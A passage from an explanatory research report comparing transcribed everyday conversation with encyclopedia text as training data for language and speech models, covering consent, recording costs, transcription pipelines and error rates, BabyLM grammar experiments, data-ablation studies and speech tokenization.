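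These rules are hard to follow with a device that records all day. The wearer can agree to be recorded, but a shop assistant or a friend's child cannot agree to a recording they don't know about. The blog post that counts the words in a human life assumes that people hear two words in conversation for every one they speak, so two thirds of the conversation a wearable recorder picks up would come from people other than its owner.

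People who agree to be recorded also haven't necessarily agreed to later uses of the recording. Tidwell and colleagues left out studies whose participants had not consented to further analysis. They published their word counts but withheld the recordings and transcripts to protect participants' privacy. An AI developer would need broader permission than these researchers had. In August 2025 a Californian sued Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and takes notes, alleging that the company had recorded him without his consent and used such recordings to train its software.

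A voice can also identify the speaker. Illinois treats a voiceprint, a set of measurements that identifies one speaker, as biometric data. A company needs written consent before it collects one and may not sell it. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person. A plain recording is not a voiceprint, but the first step in processing conversations is usually to run software that measures voices to work out who is speaking when. Courts could decide that some of those measurements count as voiceprints. A developer can lower this risk by keeping only the transcript, though any names and secrets in it remain.

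### What a recorded conversation costs

In September 2025 an app called Neon offered users up to 30 cents a minute for recordings of their phone calls, which it would sell to AI companies. It recorded only the user's side unless the other person also had the app, presumably because of the consent laws. Within days it was among the most downloaded iPhone apps in the United States, then went offline after the news site TechCrunch found that users could access other people's recordings and transcripts.

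At thirty cents a minute, or $18 an hour, the 89 million hours of conversation needed for a trillion tokens would cost about $1.6 billion, before any payment to the second speaker and the app's own margin. A trillion tokens of books would cost about $86 million at the $10 a book that AI companies reportedly offer publishers. Conversations would have to be almost twenty times as useful per token as books to be worth the price as text. A company building a voice assistant might still pay it, because a model can't learn from books how people take turns speaking.

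Some developers pay for imitations of everyday conversation. For *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), a model that listens and talks at the same time, the developers had a language model write casual dialogues and hired professional actors, who knew what the recordings were for, to perform them in a studio and partly improvise.

A company that sells a recording device is paid by the people it records, instead of paying them. Amazon bought Bee, the maker of a wristband that listens throughout the day, in July 2025, and Meta bought Limitless, which made a recording pendant, that December. A million people wearing such devices would say about 6 trillion tokens in a year, more than five times as many as Xiaomi's audio contains. Whether a company may train on that speech depends on what the wearers have agreed to and, in states like California, on whether everyone they talk to consents.

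## How does everyday talk differ from an encyclopedia article as training material?

A stranger can learn far more from an encyclopedia article than from a transcript of dinner-table talk of the same length. The two passages below have 57 words each, and the first is an invented conversation between two people at dinner.

> "Did you ring them?" "Yeah, I, um, I rang this morning." "And?" "Thursday." "Thursday!" "That's what he said. Not before." "What about the other one? The one your brother had?" "No, no, he's worse. Can you pass me that?" "This?" "No, the, yeah. Thanks. So we just wait, then." "I suppose so. It's only dripping a bit."

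The second passage imitates an encyclopedia. It is also invented, but its facts are real.

> Lake Baikal is a freshwater lake in southern Siberia, Russia. It is the deepest lake in the world, with a maximum depth of 1,642 metres, and holds about a fifth of the world's unfrozen fresh surface water. The lake is about 636 kilometres long. It is home to the Baikal seal, a species that lives nowhere else.

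The second passage gives a stranger eight facts: where the lake is, its depth, its length, its share of the world's fresh water, that its water is fresh, that it is the world's deepest lake, that a kind of seal lives there, and that this seal lives nowhere else. A stranger can work out from the conversation that something is dripping, that a man can't come before Thursday, and that one speaker has a brother. Nobody outside the house could use these facts without knowing who the people are or which Thursday they mean. Most readers will guess that the couple are waiting for a plumber, but only because they already know about dripping taps.

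The conversation contains things the article lacks. One speaker says "And?" to ask for the rest of the story, and repeats "Thursday!" as a complaint. A model that has to talk with people needs many examples like these.

Linguists measure how much of a text carries content by the share of its words that are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and the like. *Linguistic complexity of EFL writing with different levels of English proficiency*, a study of university students' English essays, cites the linguist Ure's rule of thumb that these words usually make up more than 40 percent of writing and less than 40 percent of speech. By a rough count, they make up 49 percent of the Baikal passage and 25 percent of the conversation. The students' essays averaged 47 to 50 percent, and those with the lowest marks had the highest share, so a high share doesn't make a text good.

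### Who is "he"?

Conversation contains few names. *WikiGUM* (Lin and Zeldes, 2021) marked every mention of a named person, place or thing in 168 English documents of 12 kinds, and linked each one to a Wikipedia article where one existed. *OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) used the same documents to study references to anything that comes up more than once, and counted how many were names and how many were pronouns.

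| Kind of text | Named mentions per 1,000 tokens | Pronouns among repeated references | Names among repeated references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 71% | 4% |
| How-to guides | 6 | 49% | 3% |
| Textbooks | 35 | 35% | 23% |
| News | 87 | 19% | 44% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 136 | 34% | 40% |

Only five of the documents are conversations, and biographies are unusually full of names, so the 25-fold gap between them is an extreme case. How-to guides contain almost as few names as conversations, but a stranger can still use them because they explain a task from the beginning. A transcript without names is a poor source of facts mainly when it also lacks explanation.

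Speakers can leave a lot out because they share the time, the place and often years of background, as Biber and Gray explain in *Is conversation more grammatically complex than academic writing?* (2011). One document that Zhu and colleagues used is a video blog in which a radiologist talks about "crushing ultrasounds", then about "crushing these all day", and finally says that "they" are probably cough drops. Viewers could presumably see the cough drops, but the software that matches pronouns to what they refer to confused them with the ultrasounds.

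That software still scored slightly better on conversation (68 out of 100) than on biographies (66), partly because Zhu and colleagues told it who was speaking. It only has to work out that "he" and "him" refer to the same person, which is much easier than finding out who that person is, because the transcript usually doesn't contain that information.

In conversation, listeners who don't understand can ask, but an encyclopedia's readers can't, so its writers have to answer the likely questions in advance. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared 12 languages from 8 families and found that in all of them listeners frequently signal that a message was unclear, so that the speaker can fix it. In one of Biber and Gray's recordings, a man says he went to the Institute of Terror and his friend replies, "You went to where?"

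### Vocabulary, subjects and grammar

Unscripted talk uses the same words again and again. *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations* (Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,655 video chats between strangers with the dialogue of 589 films. The ratio of different words to total words averaged 0.17 in the chats and 0.24 in the films. At average lengths of about 5,600 words for the chats and 5,100 for the films, that is roughly 950 different words per chat and 1,230 per film. A film has more characters and scenes than a single chat, which probably explains part of the difference.

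The ratio depends on length, since any text runs out of new words as it goes on. Fehr and colleagues describe this with Heaps' law:

N(t) ∼ t^β

where t is the number of words so far, N(t) is the number of different words among them, and β is between 0 and 1. If β were 0.6, ten times as much text would contain only about four times as many different words. Single film scenes of about 156 words have a ratio of 0.64, so a comparison is fair only between texts of similar length.

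According to *Utilisation de la linguistique en reconnaissance de la parole*, a survey of the use of linguistics in speech recognition, 20 million words of French newspapers contained 215,000 different words, while 20 million words of French radio and television news from the same year contained 127,000. The gap is probably wider for everyday speech, because news programmes are closer to writing than family talk is. However, *How the Probabilistic Structure of Grammatical Context Shapes Speech* reports that English adjectives tend to be more varied in speech than in writing, although nouns are less varied.

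People also use numbers differently in conversation. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in a 100-million-word collection of British English. Informative texts contained more kinds of numbers, more decimals and larger values than conversation and fiction did. A number like a lake's depth of 1,642 metres rarely comes up in conversation.

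Vocabulary is only an indirect measure of how many subjects people talk about. The conversations Biber and Gray quote give some idea of the range. In one, two friends discuss free tickets and whether an attraction is scary. In another, a family talks about a relative who avoids restaurants that forbid smoking, and about how one of them changed after heart surgery. Encyclopedias cover heart surgery but not how a person tells the family about it. The speakers also rely on memory. One tells a story about a party and says he has forgotten what it was for and why it was at a friend's house.

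The grammar of talk differs too, though it isn't simpler. Biber and Gray compared 4.2 million words of American conversation, recorded by volunteers, with 2.9 million words of research articles. The conversations had about twice as many dependent clauses. "You know you could get what you wanted" has one clause inside another, but it's easy to follow. Academic writers instead pack information into noun phrases, such as "the mechanism for penetration of protein through the ovariole wall", which has no verb.

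The most common sentence structures in speech often differ from those in writing. *Counting trees* (2025) found only partial overlap between speech and writing in English and Slovenian, even when comparing the 200 most frequent structures from each source. The overlap stayed low when the comparison left out self-corrections and words such as "well", so a developer can't turn talk into prose just by deleting them.

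### False starts

Everyday talk contains many stumbles to delete. In natural English conversation, 5 to 10 percent of words involve a disfluency, such as "um", a repeated word or an abandoned sentence, according to Shriberg's *to errr is human*. When people talk to a computer in a tightly limited exchange, the rate is under 1 percent. A company that records customers' commands to a voice assistant therefore collects much tidier speech than those customers use with each other.

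Transcripts leave out part of this difference. According to Language Log, a blog by linguists, transcribers tend to omit "um" and "uh" because listeners don't remember hearing them and the text reads better without them. The transcribers of Fisher, the collection of telephone calls, had instructions to write them down but also to work fast. The omissions do little harm to a model that learns from text, but a model that is supposed to understand hesitant speakers needs the hesitations.

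### From recording to transcript

An encyclopedia article is already text, but a developer has to turn a recording of everyday talk into text, and every step can lose or distort something. The first step is to find the parts that contain speech. For *MOSS-Speech* (2025), a model that listens and talks, a Shanghai group collected about 9 million hours of audio from the internet, and only about 4 million were left after software removed the parts without speech.

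The same group describes the remaining steps in the *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text aloud:

1. Software reduces background noise and evens out the volume.
2. A second program works out who speaks when. It produces a list of speaker labels with start and end times, drops pieces shorter than a tenth of a second, and joins neighbouring pieces by the same speaker.
3. Speech recognition software writes out the words, with tags for speakers, laughter and music.
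4. Simple rules discard a transcript if it is empty, if a phrase occurs more than six times in a row, or if words make up less than a fifth of it. A language model then discards transcripts with repeated passages or cut-off sentences and removes the tags for sounds.
5. The developers check the transcript against the sound. They keep a segment only if two automatic ratings of sound quality are high enough, if the audio and the text appear to be in the same language, and if the number of characters per second is plausible. Far too many characters suggest that the software invented words, and far too few suggest long silences.

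The developers rate sound quality on the original recording, since noise removal can distort the ratings. They also discard any segment whose transcript shows a second speaker. If any of the dinner conversation survived, it would be in separate scraps with one voice each, and the line "No, the, yeah" might be rejected as a broken sentence. This filtering suits a model that reads aloud, but it removes the exchange between speakers.

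Where one person's turn ends in a conversation is a matter of judgement. The video chats that Fehr and colleagues used came with four ways of dividing them into turns, and the number of turns depends on which is used. Speech also has no punctuation, so whoever makes the transcript has to add it. Grammar software counted 598,000 interjections, such as "wow", in their data with punctuation and 1.5 million without it.

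### How many words the software gets wrong

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in a correct transcript. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, tested many speech recognition models on the same recordings. The table shows the results for Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI released in 2023.

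| Recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean reading | 2.0% |
| TED talks | 3.9% |
| Phone calls between strangers | 13.2% |
| Phone calls between family or friends | 14.0% |
| Meetings, a headset for each speaker | 16.0% |
| Dinner parties in people's homes | 26.8% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 34.2% |

The two rows for meetings come from the same collection, so the main difference is the microphone. A headset picks up mostly its wearer, while a microphone across the room picks up echoes and several voices at once, and the error rate more than doubles. At the dinner-party rate, about 15 of the 57 words in the invented conversation would be wrong. If "Thursday" were one of them, the transcript would lose the conversation's only useful information.

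Newer speech recognition software probably makes fewer mistakes, but accuracy improves more slowly on difficult recordings than on easy ones. Whisper's smallest English model had error rates of 5.6 percent on clean recordings of people reading aloud and 50.3 percent on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The large model, with almost 40 times as many parameters, made about two thirds fewer errors on the reading but only about one third fewer on the meetings.

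### Spotting bad transcripts

Many recordings on the internet come with a transcript, but a person may not have written it, and it may not match the audio. Ngo and colleagues collected 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts and tested filters for finding the bad transcripts. For each filter, they trained a small speech recognition model on the transcripts that passed, then measured its average error rate on 14 sets of short recordings.

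| Filter | Hours left (millions) | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and text both in English, no other filter | 2.01 | 37.2% |
| Also drop text mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1.37 | 32.4% |
| Also drop text in which a line repeats the one before | 1.21 | 22.7% |
| Drop text with repeated lines or mostly in capitals | 1.14 | 21.9% |
| Drop text that differs too much from a machine transcript | 0.91 | 20.7% |

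The first two signs suggest that speech recognition software wrote the transcript, since some programs write everything in one case and some get stuck and repeat a line. The last filter looks for transcripts that belong to another recording or have slipped out of step with the sound. Ngo and colleagues ran speech recognition on each recording and compared the result with its transcript. They discarded a transcript if the two differed by more than about half of the words, and a short segment if they differed by more than 70 percent.

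Filtering out texts that don't match a machine transcript of the recording works because the machine transcript, even with mistakes, is usually close enough to show that a text is about something else. It probably works less well on everyday talk. Where the software gets a third of the words wrong, some careful human transcripts will look like mismatches, and the filter will throw them away. A rule against repeated lines can also remove exchanges in which people really did repeat each other, as with "Thursday." and "Thursday!" A developer who filters speech this way ends up with clearer but less natural recordings.

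### What each source has to be like

The next table compares an encyclopedia article with a recorded conversation, used either as a transcript for a model that learns from text or as audio for a voice assistant.

| Requirement | Encyclopedia article | Transcript of everyday talk | Recording for a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Essential, and editors check it | Rarely checked, so a poor source of facts | Matters little if the model learns its facts elsewhere |
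| Self-contained context | Essential, since readers can't ask | Usually missing; notes on speakers and setting would help | Less important, since the model mainly learns how people respond |
| Duplication | Remove copies on other sites | Remove software loops and call-centre scripts | Keep natural echoes and murmurs of agreement |
| Transcription error | None | The main technical risk, from 2% to over 30% | Matters where training pairs sound with text |
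| Sound quality | Does not apply | Matters only for accurate transcription | Essential, though a model also needs some noise to cope with real rooms |
| Speaker separation | Does not apply | A correct label for each speaker | A separate channel for each speaker, with the overlaps intact |
| Naturalness | Undesirable, since editing is what makes the article clear | Useful for learning casual language | Essential |
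| Consent | An open licence covers Wikipedia | Everyone in the conversation, and names may need removing | Everyone in the conversation, whose voices can identify them |

A developer who wants a model to store facts should prefer the encyclopedia, because when training time is limited, text with few facts for its length takes the place of text that would teach the model more. *MOSS-Speech* refers to the "low knowledge density" of natural speech. To compensate, its developers started from a model that had already learned from text, and they had software read educational web pages aloud, which added 142,000 hours to some 3.8 million hours of real audio.

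The MOSS-Speech group could not find enough natural recordings of people talking with a voice assistant, so they had software read written questions and answers aloud. They first shortened long answers, put tables and formulas into words, and dropped long passages of code. This produced 1.5 million question-and-answer pairs in clear voices, but with none of the interruptions of real talk, which encyclopedic text also lacks.

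It is hard to record natural talk with each speaker on a clean, separate channel, because people sound most natural when they forget the microphone. Phone and video calls are a good compromise, since every caller already has a microphone. Callers also have to put into words what the other person can't see, so a transcript of a call probably makes more sense to a stranger than one of a family dinner.

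### The talk that models rarely see

Some critics want models to learn from conversation for a different reason. They worry that people will pick up the models' habits. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer argue that models are trained on writing and on film and television scripts, but on very little of the unscripted talk that makes up most of human language. Online text, for example, is a skewed sample because people are crueller online than face to face, and their quarrels stay online while their spoken apologies go unrecorded.

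Schneier and Palmer compare this with history. Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin, and his work contains 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", which makes the Romans seem more devoted to their republic than they may have been. Schneier and Palmer argue that film dialogue doesn't fix the problem because it is scripted and favours certain situations. Police dramas, for example, make up a quarter of prime-time television. Figures from Fehr and colleagues support the point about scripting, since people repeat words more in real conversations than film characters do.

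The essay gives less support for its claims about cause. Its main example is ChatGPT's answer to "I hate Beth!", a long, formulaic expression of sympathy where a friend would say a few words. That habit may come from the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to be a helpful assistant, rather than from a lack of conversations in pretraining. Training data also already includes some unscripted talk, in transcripts of online videos.

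Developers also filter out much casual language when they select educational web pages. Recording more talk would add little casual language to the training data if the same filters removed it. Schneier and Palmer don't propose a solution. They expect serious privacy concerns if companies paid people to record their phone calls on a large scale.

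## What do models learn from transcribed talk compared with written text?

Small models learn grammar about as well from transcribed talk as from encyclopedia articles. The evidence on other abilities is much weaker. The controlled studies use too little text to teach a model many facts or much reasoning, and the companies that trained large models on conversation haven't shown what that data contributed. No published experiment appears to compare transcripts of everyday speech with encyclopedic text in a large model.

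### The BabyLM challenge

Much of the evidence on grammar comes from BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023. Contestants train a model on at most 100 million words or, in a smaller class, 10 million. The larger limit is roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 24 to 84 million words, or 2 to 7 million a year.

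The BabyLM organisers supply a collection of text that is more than half transcribed speech, because most of the language a hearing child meets is spoken. They also wanted to test grammar fairly, since passives are far more common in writing and words like "I" and "you" are more common in speech. The table compares the first collection with the one for the fourth round, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

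| Source | 2023 (millions of words) | 2026 (millions of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 21.8 |
| Talk between adults and children | 4.2 | 28.4 |
| Recorded British dialogue | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| American telephone calls | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | none |
| Books and children's stories | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10.1 | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15.3 |

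BabyLM's organisers count subtitles as speech, which puts the share of speech at 56 percent in 2023 and 59 percent in 2026. But film dialogue is scripted. Unscripted speech, which includes only the talk with children, the British dialogue and the telephone calls, rose from 14 to 37 percent. All of the increase came from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and their carers. About 90 percent of its English part involves children aged two to five, so BabyLM provides little evidence about how models learn from adults talking to each other.

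The fourth round adds a class for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. According to *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), conversation makes up 79 percent of the Chinese text supplied, 37 percent of the English and 3 percent of the Dutch. If a model does better in one of these languages than in another, the different mix of sources could be the reason.

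### Grammar

The contest's main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps." The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent.

The best model of the first round scored 85 percent after training on 98 million words. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84. A model therefore needs very little text by industry standards to do well on this test. An ordinary model trained on the same 98 million words scored 75, so design mattered a great deal. The best entries learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it, instead of predicting the next word.

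Contestants may also replace the supplied text with their own. The winner of the second round trained on equal parts of the BabyLM collection, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which is synthetic text. Only about 19 percent of that mixture was transcribed speech, and the model scored 86 percent, the best result in any round that Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The winner of the 10-million-word class in the third round used no talk with children. A model can evidently do well with little talk, but the winners also changed the design of their models, so the contest doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

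Among experiments that change only the training text, the first result favoured talk. Huebner and colleagues found in 2021 that models learned grammar better from speech addressed to children than from Wikipedia, according to *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023). Their test, Zorro, uses sentence pairs like BLiMP's but only words that a child typically hears.

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared five sources of about 29 million words each: CHILDES, film subtitles, a blend of ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia, a sample of the BabyLM collection, and TinyDialogues, a set of conversations with children generated by GPT-4. On each source they trained a GPT-2-style model, which predicts the next word, and a RoBERTa-style model, which fills in missing words, both with about 125 million parameters. The table gives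 the scores on Zorro and on a test of word meaning, which measures how closely word similarity in the model matches people's judgments, with 1 being perfect agreement.

| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 (%) | Word meaning, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa (%) | Word meaning, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with children (CHILDES) | 78.3 | 0.24 | 58.4 | 0.14 |
| Invented conversations | 78.5 | 0.42 | 78.5 | 0.27 |
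| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 0.32 | 60.8 | 0.34 |
| Film subtitles | 81.0 | 0.38 | 62.6 | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9 | 0.42 | 59.4 | 0.30 |

GPT-2 learned grammar equally well from CHILDES, a collection of real talk with children, and from Wikipedia, within the variation between repeated runs. It did best on the mixture, so variety probably helps a small model. Four of the five RoBERTa models scored not far above guessing, so the small differences between them are hard to interpret. Both GPT-2 and RoBERTa learned word meaning better from Wikipedia than from CHILDES.

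Feng and colleagues suggest that the real conversations did poorly because they contain false starts and garbled words and come mostly from very young children. Utterances in CHILDES average about 4 words, compared with 13 in TinyDialogues. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered the grammar score slightly, by 1 point for GPT-2 and 2.4 for RoBERTa. Training on the conversations in order of the child's age gave no advantage over the reverse order. The team concluded that children learn from so few words because of how they learn, not because the speech they hear is unusually good training material.

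Later comparisons give mixed results too. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Both did equally well on BLiMP, but on Zorro the next-word-prediction model trained on CHILDES did better. The choice of test explains part of this difference, because 40 percent of the English sentences addressed to children are questions, and models trained on them handle question-like constructions better. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words of either Wikipedia or a mix that was about three quarters transcribed speech. GPT-2 models did better with the mix, but they hardly beat guessing at forming questions correctly, whichever text they had trained on.

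After reviewing these studies and several others, Bazin and colleagues found that transcribed speech neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt models' grammar. They also found that models learn most of their grammar within the first 10 million words. The BabyLM organisers are more optimistic about small collections, and Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first round that models can learn robust grammar from as much language as a person encounters. Neither view gives a developer with trillions of tokens a reason to buy recordings to improve grammar.

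All of these experiments are very small. Feng and colleagues trained on about a quarter of a token per parameter, roughly 80 times less than the 20-token rule, and compensated by repeating the text up to 20 or 50 times. A large model might use the same sources differently.

### What transcription errors cost

People transcribed the speech in CHILDES, but a developer with millions of hours of recordings would need software to do it. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper mainly about models that learn from sound, trained one text model on correct transcripts and another on the output of speech recognition software. It tested both on pairs of sentences that contain common and rare words. The models did about equally well at choosing the word that fits the meaning of a sentence, scoring 80.1 percent with correct transcripts and 80.5 percent with software transcripts. The model trained on software transcripts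 did much worse on the two parts of the test that cover the form of words, such as their endings and their agreement with the rest of the sentence.

Software can easily mishear a word's ending and still get the word right, which may be why grammar suffered and meaning didn't. But the second model also took the test on software transcripts, so mistakes in the test sentences account for some of its lower score. The same paper found that using software transcripts as test material lowered a model's scores on two other tests, even when it had learned from correct text.

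### Facts, reasoning and conversation

Models trained on 100 million words learn very little about the world, whatever the mix of training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that every entry scored below 60 percent on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge on which guessing scores 50 percent. At this scale, comparing talk with encyclopedia articles as sources of facts would mostly show that both datasets are too small.

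Reasoning is out of reach for the same reason. Tests of reasoning in large models often put a few worked examples in the prompt and expect the model to follow them. According to research that Charpentier and colleagues cite, the internal mechanism for this develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 20 to 40 times as much as BabyLM's larger class allows. In one test that small models can attempt, the model reads about objects moving in and out of numbered boxes and has to identify what each box contains. Some models' scores on this test fell and then rose during training, so it's a poor basis for comparing sources.

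There is slightly more evidence on conversation. The first round included a test of turn-taking, in which the reply to "Can I…?" should begin with "You", not "I". The set it belonged to covered dialogue, questions and word categories, and on that set the best BabyLM model scored 77 percent and Llama 2 scored 75. But using the right pronoun is a small part of talking to people. A paper at the 2025 workshop tested whether models recognise when a speaker breaks the ordinary conventions of cooperative talk, such as staying relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

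In another paper at that workshop, a small model's replies became more grammatical and better connected to the conversation after further training with the American telephone calls and a larger "teacher" model. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that recorded talk improves a model's conversation, but much of the improvement may have come from the teacher.

Models trained on BabyLM's text sometimes produced hate speech, which made longer exchanges with a teacher model difficult. Researchers then found the collection more toxic than the text used to train BERT, a much larger Google model from 2018, although BabyLM's organisers had meant their collection to resemble a child's experience. The organisers filtered out toxic text for the 2026 round.

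### Removing one source at a time

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, studied models large enough to learn facts. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all of the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, and then trained nine more, each without one kind of source. They gave every model the same extra training in answering questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

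The table shows how the scores changed when a source was missing. Some of the questions draw on Wikipedia and others test common sense.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | All questions | Wikipedia questions | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −3.2 | −8.0 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | −2.0 | −5.8 |
| Medical papers | 15% | −1.2 | −0.3 | −5.9 |
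| Legal text | 9% | −0.6 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 | −4.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | −0.5 | −5.8 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Social text | 1% | +0.4 | −0.8 | −3.5 |

Web pages and books mattered most. Removing Wikipedia reduced performance only slightly, even on questions about Wikipedia, presumably because many other pages contain the same facts. Wikipedia is also about a thirteenth the size of the Common Crawl part, and relative to its size it helped about five times as much as Common Crawl on those questions. Books gave the largest overall benefit for their size.

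Removing social text, the nearest thing to conversation in the experiment, slightly raised the average score. This is weak evidence against training on talk, because people typed this text, it made up only 1 percent of the collection, and the team tested question answering, not conversation. The experiment also trained only one model for each missing source, so a change of 0.4 in the average could easily be chance. Some of the larger changes look unreliable too. Removing computer code appeared to lower the common-sense score by 5.8, more than removing Wikipedia did, and removing Wikipedia raised the score on another group of questions by 7.2.

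Longpre and colleagues recommend using nearly every available source and working to add more books and more varied web pages. They did not measure grammar separately, and their experiments can't show what would have happened if social text had made up a tenth or half of the mixture.

### Conversation in large models

Google has trained large models on such mixtures. Longpre and colleagues list the sources behind well-known models, counting forums, social media and conversations as dialogue. By their figures, dialogue made up 28 percent of the text for Google's GLaM and 50 percent for both PaLM and the conversational model LaMDA, also from Google. Wikipedia made up 4 percent of PaLM's text. Meta's LLaMA had 2 percent dialogue, and they list no dialogue for GPT-3 or Chinchilla.

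PaLM, a 2022 model, was trained on 780 billion tokens, about 390 billion of them dialogue, mostly social media conversations. Transcribing 35 million hours of speech would produce as much text as that dialogue. PaLM was among the most capable models of its time, so a model can evidently be trained on that much conversation without ruining its knowledge or reasoning. We don't know whether PaLM would have been better with less dialogue, because the models trained without it also differ from PaLM in size and design. The "brain rot" experiments, in which training on popular Twitter posts damaged finished models, don't settle this either, because those models were trained on the posts last, with no other text mixed in.

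Social media conversations are also easier to learn from than dinner-table talk, because the writers can't point at things in the room and their words reach the model without transcription errors. In the most prominent use of actual speech, OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained GPT-4 on the text, according to an April 2024 New York Times report. Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio* explains that the company had run short of reliable English text in 2021.

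YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had said days earlier that transcribing videos to train AI would be a "clear violation" of the site's rules, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*. Fortune (2024) adds that Google's own use of the videos may have infringed their creators' copyrights.

The amount of text was small. A million hours of continuous talk is about 11 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. OpenAI has not published the size or mixture of GPT-4's training data. The episode shows that a leading company thought transcripts were worth considerable trouble and legal risk, but it does not show what GPT-4 learned from them. Much of YouTube is made for an audience, so its speakers explain things more fully than people do in private talk.

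### The missing experiment

A large company could afford a direct comparison. It could train four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, following the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Nine tenths of each model's text would be the same filtered web pages, with copies of Wikipedia articles removed. The last tenth, 3 billion tokens, would be Wikipedia for the first model, transcripts of everyday speech for the second, more web pages for the third, and Wikipedia with as many errors as the transcripts for the fourth. Comparing the first and fourth models would show how much harm the errors do, apart from any effect of what people talk about.

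The developer would need to train each version several times, because the differences between versions may be no larger than chance variation. BLiMP could measure grammar, and questions answered from memory could measure factual knowledge, with separate scores for facts that Wikipedia contains and facts it doesn't. School science and mathematics problems could measure reasoning. To compare conversation, the developer would give every model the same short training as an assistant, and people would then rate the replies without knowing which model produced them.

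Each run would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of the estimate for training Grok 4. The speech would be the expensive part, because 3 billion tokens is about 267,000 hours of talk. *DuplexChat* has slightly more than that in English, but it comes from internet recordings. The same amount of private conversation would cost nearly $5 million at the 30 cents a minute that the app Neon offered for phone calls, before paying the second speaker.

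The result might also change with model size, as it did when Mohri and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered text. Repeating the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model would take 1.2 million hours of talk. If the models trained on talk gave better replies and lost few facts, companies would have a reason to pay for transcripts. If their replies were no better, the case for recording everyday speech would depend on the value of the audio itself.

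## Can a model learn from the sound itself?

A model can learn some grammar and a little common sense from sound alone, but this takes far more computing power than learning them from text. By the best-known estimate, a speech model needs a 1,400-fold increase in compute, roughly, to make the same gain in grammar that a text model makes with a 10-fold increase. Developers of large speech models now nearly always add text, usually by starting from a trained text model.

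### From sound to tokens

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 24,000 for each second. A language model needs a sequence of items from a fixed list, so the developer first converts the recording into speech tokens. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, did this in three steps:

1. HuBERT, a model that other researchers had trained on raw recordings, describes each 25th of a second of sound with a list of numbers.
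2. A sorting program puts similar slices of sound into 500 groups and replaces each slice with the number of its group. That number is the speech token.
3. A language model trains on the sequence of tokens by predicting the next one, as it would with text.

Another program, a vocoder, can turn predicted tokens back into sound. The training includes no information about where words begin or how people spell them.

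Cuervo and Marxer's 160,000 hours of English speech came to 10.9 billion tokens, or about 68,000 an hour. A transcript has about 11,250 an hour, so training the same model once on the audio takes six times the compute. The models in this experiment could use only the previous 2,050 tokens, which is less than two minutes of speech but would be about 11 minutes of transcript. Extending that span takes much more compute because a standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so twice the length takes about four times as many comparisons.

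Tokens of this kind record which sounds a person made but little about the voice. Capturing the voice takes many more.

| Form of the speech | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 3 |
| HuBERT tokens (Cuervo and Marxer) | 19 |
| Tokens for words and voice, from a Stanford-led study | 100 |
| Tokens for words and voice in *MiMo-Audio* | 200 |

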